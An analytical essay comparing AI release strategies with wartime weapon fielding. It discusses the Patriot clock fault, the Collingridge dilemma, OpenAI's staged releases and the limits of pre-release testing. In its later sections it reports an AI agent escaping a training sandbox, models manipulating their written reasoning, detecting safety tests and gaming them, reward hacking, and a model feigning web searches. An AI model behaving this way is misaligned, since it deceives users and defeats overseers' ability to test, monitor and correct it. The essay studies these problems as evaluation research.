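# Learning from Deployment or Testing Before It: AI Rollout and the Wartime Record

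## What is the choice between testing first and learning from use?

The builders of a complicated system can find its faults by testing it before people depend on it, or by putting it to use, watching for failures and correcting them. Nearly every project does some of both, so the practical question is how much testing should come before the first real use.

Testing takes time, and meanwhile people go without the system's benefits. It also misses faults, because testers can try only the conditions they think of and have the resources to reproduce. Real use adds conditions nobody planned. But the people who create those conditions are also the ones the faults hurt, and many of them never agreed to take part in an experiment.

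AI companies face this choice with every new model, and several of them argue that gradual release makes later models safer. Armed forces faced it long before. In wartime they have often sent weapons to the front after little testing and used combat reports to fix them, with results ranging from good to disastrous.

### How an AI system reaches its users

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the developer's own staff, a limited group or the public. For a large AI model, it comes late in a long process. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes that process from data collection to monitoring after release.

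Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text, images or sound for weeks or months, then refine it for particular uses. Before the model is put to real use, developers or outsiders test it, a stage called pre-deployment evaluation. They measure what the model can do, look for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend) and try jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards). In practice the two stages overlap, because developers alternate between refining and testing a model until the results satisfy them. A newer complication is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

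The first real use of a model is often internal deployment, when the company's own staff use it, sometimes well before any customer sees it. Next comes limited access for selected customers or outside testers, and then general release. The public usually gets more than the model itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Testing the model alone therefore leaves part of the product untested.

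In a staged release, a company gives one system to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to continue. In iterative deployment, it releases a series of systems and uses what it learns from each one's use to make the next safer. Both policies are easier to defend if the company can do a rollback, which means withdrawing the system or restoring its previous version. This is possible if the company runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may have kept a copy.

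### How a weapon reaches the field

The usual military sequence is similar. In development trials, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, its intended users try it under conditions meant to resemble combat. The next step is fielding, the military word for deployment.

American law specifies this order in some detail. The U.S. Code's section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until that testing is complete and the Director, a civilian appointed by the President, has reported the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Computer modelling and simulation alone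 do not count as operational testing. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in combat.

In wartime, a faster sequence replaces this one. The Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019) covers equipment that the department can field in less than two years, with ceilings of $525 million for development and testing and $3.065 billion for procurement. It allows managers to tailor or waive regulatory requirements and directs them to run steps in parallel where possible. A programme outside the Director's oversight may need only a short operational assessment before the equipment goes out. For a programme under that oversight, the Director approves a plan for assessing the equipment after deployment. The usual master plan for testing is "generally not necessary", according to DAU's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the department's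 training university. Under separate department rules on urgent needs, commanders should get a partial solution now rather than wait for immature technology to improve.

In the United States, at least, official procedure allows equipment to be fielded before testing is finished, with much of the assessment done after deployment. The reason appears in the 2019 instruction, which requires managers comparing options to consider the risk to the commander who asked for the equipment if nothing effective arrives in time. When a major weapon goes into use early under the ordinary law, the Director must still send Congress the test report as soon as practicable.

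### The five steps of the feedback loop

Assessment after deployment helps only if what happens in the field leads to changes in the system. The feedback loop, the path from a failure in use to its repair, has five steps, and each can break down in a different way.

1. A failure occurs. Some faults appear only after long use, at large scale or under attack, so a quiet first month proves little. Others do irreversible harm the first time, and then the lesson comes too late for the people it concerns.
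2. Someone notices. Users may put the failure down to bad luck or their own mistake, or may have nobody to tell. Sometimes nothing was recording.
3. Someone finds the cause, and also how bad the failure can get. This takes records. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that without reliable logs of what a military AI system recommended and why, commanders cannot diagnose mistakes. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, writing as an employee of the AI contractor Scale AI, points to a duller obstacle: getting data from the field back to developers without disrupting operations.
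4. Someone makes a repair. The repair may be expensive, may cause a new fault, or may require an institution to admit that it was wrong.
5. The repair reaches every user. Equipment may be far away, users may not install the update, and copies of published weights are beyond the developer's reach.

The failure of an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the 1991 Gulf War shows all five steps. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the dates. The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, where it would shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, move often, and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it stood in fixed positions, sometimes ran for days, and faced Iraqi Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

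The fault was in how the computer handled time. It counted in tenths of a second and converted the count using 24-bit arithmetic. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so every tick added an error of roughly a ten-millionth of a second. The computed time was off by 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and by 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The radar used this time to predict where a Scud would appear next and searched only a small area around that point, so the error shifted the search area by about 55 metres after 8 hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours.

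American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders did use them. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. It found the cause, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. It did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the calculation is simple. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so 20 per cent at 8 hours means 50 per cent at 20 hours, when a Patriot can no longer track a Scud. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number.

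On 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

Much of this loop worked. Going from data to a finished repair in five days during a war is fast. The serious failure was in the third step, where officials understood the cause but not its severity, and that failure made the slow delivery fatal. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An order to restart every few hours would probably have been enough, and officials could have sent it by message while the software waited for transport.

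The case partly supports both sides. Real use exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. But a long enough run on a test range would have exposed it too, and the Army ran an endurance test afterwards. Presumably nobody had thought to run one earlier because nobody expected a Patriot to stay switched on for four days.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The feedback loop works only if someone can still change the system after learning about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that this was often not the case. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

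*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but by then too many other things depended on the car as it was. This is called lock-in, when a known or discoverable fault persists because changing course has become costly or unwelcome.

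*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Iterative deployment can be read as an attempt to get around this by releasing systems early enough to learn from them while they are still easy to change. Whether it succeeds depends on whether developers can learn and make changes before the technology becomes entrenched, and with AI there may not be much time. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, about three years after ChatGPT's launch. They also describe a version of the dilemma that faces governments, the "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive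 evidence leaves people exposed.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake and undo its harm quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment. A staged AI release with a working rollback follows his advice fairly closely, while publishing a model's weights goes against it, though doing so may have other merits.

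Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes takes money and time, and how much is worth spending depends on how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge held that nobody can predict this early on. If he was right, his advice cannot guide any particular decision, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial and the precautions a waste. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible course may be just as reasonable.

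He responds by dropping the sharp line between early ignorance and late knowledge. Predictability is a matter of degree, and the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and it gives testing a role that Collingridge's own account leaves unclear. Even an imperfect evaluation gives some idea of how large the mistakes could be, which helps in deciding how cautiously to release the system and how much to spend on being able to withdraw it.

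### Why war is a useful comparison

Historians use the term wartime adaptation for the changes that armed forces make to weapons, tactics or aims during a war in response to experience. It is informative here partly because the pressures are obvious. The need is urgent, so everyone involved can see the harm that delay causes, and testing is limited. Mistakes kill people, including the side's own soldiers, which gives commanders a strong reason to learn.

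Wars also produce many written records, including orders, unit reports, official inquiries and the files of operational research, which uses data and mathematics to improve how existing forces and equipment are used. Within a year of the attack on Dhahran, for example, GAO's staff had interviewed the Patriot engineers, checked the Army's explanation against the machine instructions and repeated the key calculations. Outsiders can seldom examine an AI company this closely. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, evaluated and deployed, especially those that companies use internally.

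The comparison between war and AI rollout has limits. An enemy searches for faults on purpose and changes tactics after a repair, so a military lesson can become outdated within weeks. Soldiers report problems up a chain of command, whereas a chatbot's users are strangers who may leave without reporting them. A company can also correct software on its own servers almost at once, though a faulty update spreads just as fast. Military systems are becoming more like commercial software in how quickly they can be updated. Kreps contrasts the early laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam era, which spent years in limited trials or niche roles, with Ukraine's battlefield data system Delta, which received updates within days while units were fighting.

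The military record is also biased, because inquiries follow disasters, while a fault that a mechanic fixed behind the lines may have left no record. The surviving cases can show how the feedback loop works and where it breaks, but not how often it breaks.

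## Why do AI companies say that releasing systems makes them safer?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has built up the case for iterative deployment in a series of texts since 2019. It combines four claims:

- People will use an AI system in ways that its developers cannot foresee in a laboratory.
- Watching real use gives developers evidence for better safeguards.
- Society needs time to adapt to AI, and gradual release provides it.
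- AI progress is continuous, so lessons from today's models carry over to the next ones.

In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Anthropic, a rival company, had a similar view, in which the public gets used to weaker systems and can prepare for stronger ones. Some of the four claims could be true even if others are false, and the evidence for the last is much weaker than for the first.

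### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company worried people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It meant to use what it learned from each version to decide about the next, and to give other people time to prepare. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced this staged plan in May, three months after the first release.

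The nine months produced some useful findings, which OpenAI summarised when it published the largest version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain from the final doubling in size made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed, for four ideologies, that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working detection system would probably need 99.9 per cent or better.

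OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence that they were carrying it out, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would probably miss skilled criminals and state agencies.

Of this evidence, only the forum monitoring and a collection of harmless uses, such as code completion, depended on public release. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers had partnership agreements that could give them private access, so they could presumably have done the same studies if OpenAI had published nothing. GPT-2 is therefore decent evidence for taking time over a release, but rather weak evidence that OpenAI learned much from the release itself.

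OpenAI also could not reverse any step, because it had published the weights. It could still hold back the next larger model, but this was becoming less useful. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the last stage anyway, to give later developers an example of a full staged release. Stability AI later tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages. It first offered the model on a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

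### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3's users

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, to a small group through an API, an interface that passes customers' requests to a model on the company's servers. This let staff watch how people used GPT-3 and cut off those who abused it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found over roughly the next two years.

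OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and for people writing malware with its programming model, Codex. Staff stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

At least one of OpenAI's safeguards targeted the wrong risk. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

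The available safety tests also matched real use poorly. Some used multiple-choice questions, although people were asking GPT-3 to write. Others used prompts worded unlike real requests, or left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. The company developed its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers (programs that flag text that breaks its rules), then used them to improve its models' training data.

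This account supports the claims about unforeseen uses and better safeguards well. Enough brainstorming would probably have identified medical spam as a possible use, but no laboratory can measure how many people will try it. OpenAI needed to know that to decide where to put its effort.

The account gives much less detail about the harm done while OpenAI was learning these lessons. It does not break down the misuse by type or estimate how much harm occurred before staff intervened. OpenAI admits that it responded slowly to some misuse because it had no clear policy. It also admits that it filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. OpenAI should have been able to recognize that problem without releasing the model to customers.

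OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) drew a general principle from the experience: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It says that the company releases systems to a gradually wider group of people and makes improvements as it learns. For example, OpenAI improved GPT-4's factual accuracy partly by using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect, and it reports that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. GPT-4 also differed in other ways, so this figure does not show how much the users contributed. OpenAI also spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so it was proposing to learn from use as well as from testing.

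### The comparison with drug trials

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science at the Florida Institute of Technology, finds the idea empty. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, he imagines a drug company that sells a product with known safety problems and promises to address them through "gradual iterative deployment", which nobody would accept. Drug companies have to show that their products are safe and effective in controlled trials, on volunteers who have given informed consent, and Mizrahi thinks AI companies should have to do the same. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, similarly calls OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

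One reply to Mizrahi is that medicine also learns from use. He himself mentions the phase 4 trials that follow a drug's approval and look for effects in a larger population over a longer time. Another is that a drug trial tests a particular treatment for a particular condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Mizrahi also goes too far in saying that repeated release does nothing about safety problems, since OpenAI changed its policies, tests and training data because of what GPT-3's users did.

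These replies are good arguments against requiring companies to prove everything in advance, but not against requiring some kind of trial first, since a drug reaches the fourth phase only after passing the earlier ones. They also don't solve the problem of consent. A customer who joins a limited test of an AI system is roughly like a trial volunteer, but anyone who received medical spam written with GPT-3 was not.

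The comparison therefore supports starting with small, informed groups. But a company that picks its own early users may learn less than it hopes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that staged release may not reveal every use, and that outside auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral body choose who gets early access.

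### Time to adapt

Gradual release could help society adapt even if it exposed no faults. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would give people time to become a little more suspicious of what they read. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also argued in *Our principles* (2026) that society needs time to understand and integrate each new level of AI capability. He gave the example of models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen, a threat that society as a whole has to defend against.

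However, releasing a system can also shorten the time available to prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT set off a large increase in spending on language models and brought OpenAI much more capital. If this is right, ChatGPT gave the public an earlier warning of what was coming but also made it come sooner. It is hard to know which effect was larger, and OpenAI does not try to work it out in its texts.

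Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, at first planned to release no intermediate products. In June 2024 he launched Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product", according to the technology news site OODA Loop. The product was to be a superintelligence, an AI system smarter than humans, and the company would be free of short-term commercial pressure while developing it.

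By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure, answering "Maybe" when Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought building a superintelligence might take a long time, and he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might affect his company's plans.

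Sutskever's main reason was that people need to see powerful AI because they cannot picture it from a description. He thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. He also said that any plan would include gradual release, even one that went straight to superintelligence, and that the only question was what to release first. He imagined the finished system as like a gifted 15-year-old who would still have to learn each job after deployment, partly by trial and error. As of August 2026, his company had raised $7 billion and might have been about to unveil its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

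In the same interview, Patel argued for release on different grounds. He could not think of any other engineering field in which people had made the final product safer mostly by thinking about safety. His examples were aircraft, which crash less often than they did decades ago, and the Linux operating system, in which bugs are now harder to find. Both improved because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. This is a fair point against relying on theory alone, but Patel compares use with thinking and leaves out testing, the alternative that most critics of early release have in mind. People could also try again after early failures in both technologies, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

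### The commercial interest in early release

Companies that sell access to AI have a commercial reason to favor arguments for releasing it early. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety read like "marketing" and was an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in isolation.

OpenAI has written about the conflict between safety and profit. In 2022 it reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models to the original GPT-3. It had trained InstructGPT to follow users' intentions as part of its alignment research, so in this case safety work also produced a better product. But it warned that this would not always happen, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and align, and a company that waits gives up immediate profit. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI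 paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The company said that the pause came at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't refute the argument for iterative deployment, since GPT-3's users did behave in ways the company had not expected. But it does give outsiders a reason to check the evidence, and so far they have had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account. The company decides when to release, detects much of the misuse and chooses which lessons to publish. In 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, which would have helped.

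### Do the lessons carry over to the next model?

The claim that progress is continuous is most explicit in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI used to think of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were so, people could learn little from using the earlier systems, and the best preparation would be to treat them with more caution than they seemed to need, as practice for AGI. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can make each system safer by learning from the one before, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

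Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was a main author of both the GPT-2 report and the 2022 account, objected to this history. According to Nolan, he replied that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which is what iterative deployment means. He said none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He suspected that the new version of events was meant to make caution look foolish and so shift the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

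OpenAI's version has some merit. In 2019 its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating them, so GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. But a company can rehearse for dangerous systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly, and on the main point Brundage seems to be right. In his 2026 text, Altman largely agrees with Brundage. He calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He also promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence comes in, which is a better rule than the one Brundage feared, if OpenAI follows it.

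Mowshowitz adds that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew what releasing it would do. He describes the release as a test that OpenAI could still have switched off, but the company could only have withheld the larger versions.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. But some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors, he said, and he was not convinced that the differences would have little effect. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of large jumps so far.

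A large jump from one system to the next strengthens part of OpenAI's case, because developers find it harder to foresee in a laboratory how people will use the new system and have more to learn from its use. Use can still reveal the new system's faults, provided that somebody can correct them. But what developers learned from the old system becomes a worse guide to the new one, and society has more to adapt to at once. Developers therefore have less reason to think that they are ready for what they will find.

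The best answer to Trager is probably to limit a model to a small group of users when it has changed a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners", which the US government had requested so that it could assess the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A limited preview reduces harms that grow with the number of users. It is less effective against a capability that is dangerous even when few people have it, and it does not address failures that happen before any release, such as the sandbox escape two months later.

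OpenAI qualifies the continuous world view in the same 2025 text. It says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and that if the risks became unacceptable, it might limit a system to trusted users or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

Many of the models that OpenAI was deploying in 2025 wrote out their reasoning before answering, and developers could read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that this method was becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, so reading it is a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. Experience with the older models would have given developers too much confidence in this safeguard.

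On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin reports that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be or who would check.

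## What can tests before release find, and what do they miss?

OpenAI's case for learning from use rests on the limits of testing. One limit is arithmetic and applies to any product. Others come from how people choose test questions, or from recent AI models' ability to recognise a test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails at random in a proportion *p* of its turns, where a turn is one reply to a user, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Seeing none makes high values of *p* implausible, though it doesn't prove that *p* is zero. By convention, testers take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which they would see no failures only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.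 After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

Passing tests before release is a weak guarantee for a product with many users. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 turns, testers who run 10,000 trials have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They would need about 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. If each of the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues count took just one turn, the fault would occur about 7,000 times a week.

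The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made more cautious assumptions in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they searched about 700,000 samples of real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment. They assumed that their automated audit would catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only rates above 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three gives for a sample of that size.

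How much a missed fault matters depends on its severity. People can tolerate a chatbot that lies about a web search once in 100,000 turns, but help with making a pathogen might be unacceptable even once in ten million turns. For severe faults, testers do better to look where failures are likely than to sample at random. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests are made from real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7 per cent of the tests on hateful content, but in real use it produced hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 turns. At these rates, testers need about 50 challenging prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, compared with about 7,700 random ones.

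### Narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts

The rule of three also assumes that testers run their trials under the same conditions that users will create. A thousand one-hour trials of the Patriot would never have shown it losing track of a Scud, because the clock error became disabling only after about 20 hours of continuous operation.

AI developers have a similar problem with test coverage. GPT-5.1, for example, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a fault OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It is hard to see why anyone would have written a test for this. Testing agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) only one at a time leaves another gap. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the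 size of a group of agents can change how they behave.

Even when testers know about a fault, the prompts they choose can mislead them about how common it will be. Targeted tests like Challenging Prompts are deliberately unrepresentative. That makes them good at finding faults and poor at measuring them, as results from Williams and colleagues for two kinds of forbidden content show:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
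|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing: challenging prompts failed | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing: rate in real use, per 100,000 turns | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism: challenging prompts failed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extremism: rate in real use, per 100,000 turns | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

For violent wrongdoing, the test result moved in the opposite direction to the rate in real use at every release. For extremism, all four models passed every test while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. The extremism rates are low, so chance may account for some of the movement, but staff who relied on these tests would have seen no change. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts in launch decisions.

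### Evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test by showing records of its behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4 per cent of the records from real use, and many of those showed users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

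These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. The copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and one of the tests was a mathematics competition. Whether a model detects that an algebra problem is a test matters little, because it still has to solve the problem.

A model can pass tests of honesty and obedience just by working out what the testers want. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee the model. They found it in 0.12 per cent of records from real use, 62 per cent of those from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes) and 76 per cent of those from tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Such reasoning does not necessarily change what a model does, but in March 2026 OpenAI reported that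 awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Evaluation awareness seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models could often detect tests and might then give the answers evaluators expect. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a report by the news site The Decoder, adds that OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and has "auditing agents" look for misbehaviour.

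Such monitoring is becoming harder. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The study tracked the properties that allow people to catch an agent doing something undesirable. It found that many of them were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This is a problem for both testing and learning from use.

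In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, although models might be expected to behave better when they know someone is watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

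The tests may have been harder than the real situations, since it is difficult to match the two exactly. But the researchers also experimented with what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted it in the opposite direction. For instance, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might fail because it tries too hard to finish.

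This is mildly reassuring about the six models, but it means testers cannot assume that test results are always too favorable and mark them down. To learn the size and direction of the error, they have to compare the tests with real use, and they have no data on real use of a new model before its release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which is meant to reduce all three of these problems: narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness. The idea is to take conversations that people had with an older model and see how the new one would have replied. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

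1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen before.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list of known faults and fix a grading procedure for each. Another model then grades the replies, and the share with a given fault becomes the forecast for real use.
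5. After release, staff apply the same grading to conversations with the new model and check the forecast.

Because the prompts come from real users, testers can improve coverage mostly by replaying more of them, provided the audit is good enough to detect what goes wrong. The method also removes most cues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

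The researchers tried the method on releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 faults, ranging from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use.

When deciding whether to release a model, it is most useful to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, the rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Half of the wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its test result was always zero. The simulation did clearly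 better, but the sample is small, and 9 of the 13 cases come from models whose results were already available when the researchers ran the analysis.

Predicting exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast over all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not clearly beat a naive forecast that every fault would stay as common as it had been in GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66 on a test of whether it did better).

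Their explanation is that many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. Where the rate did change by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8 of 11 faults. This is a reasonable defence, since a forecast of no change can never predict a new danger. But nobody knows which faults belong in that group until after release, so a developer who sees a predicted increase beforehand can't tell whether it is correct or an artefact.

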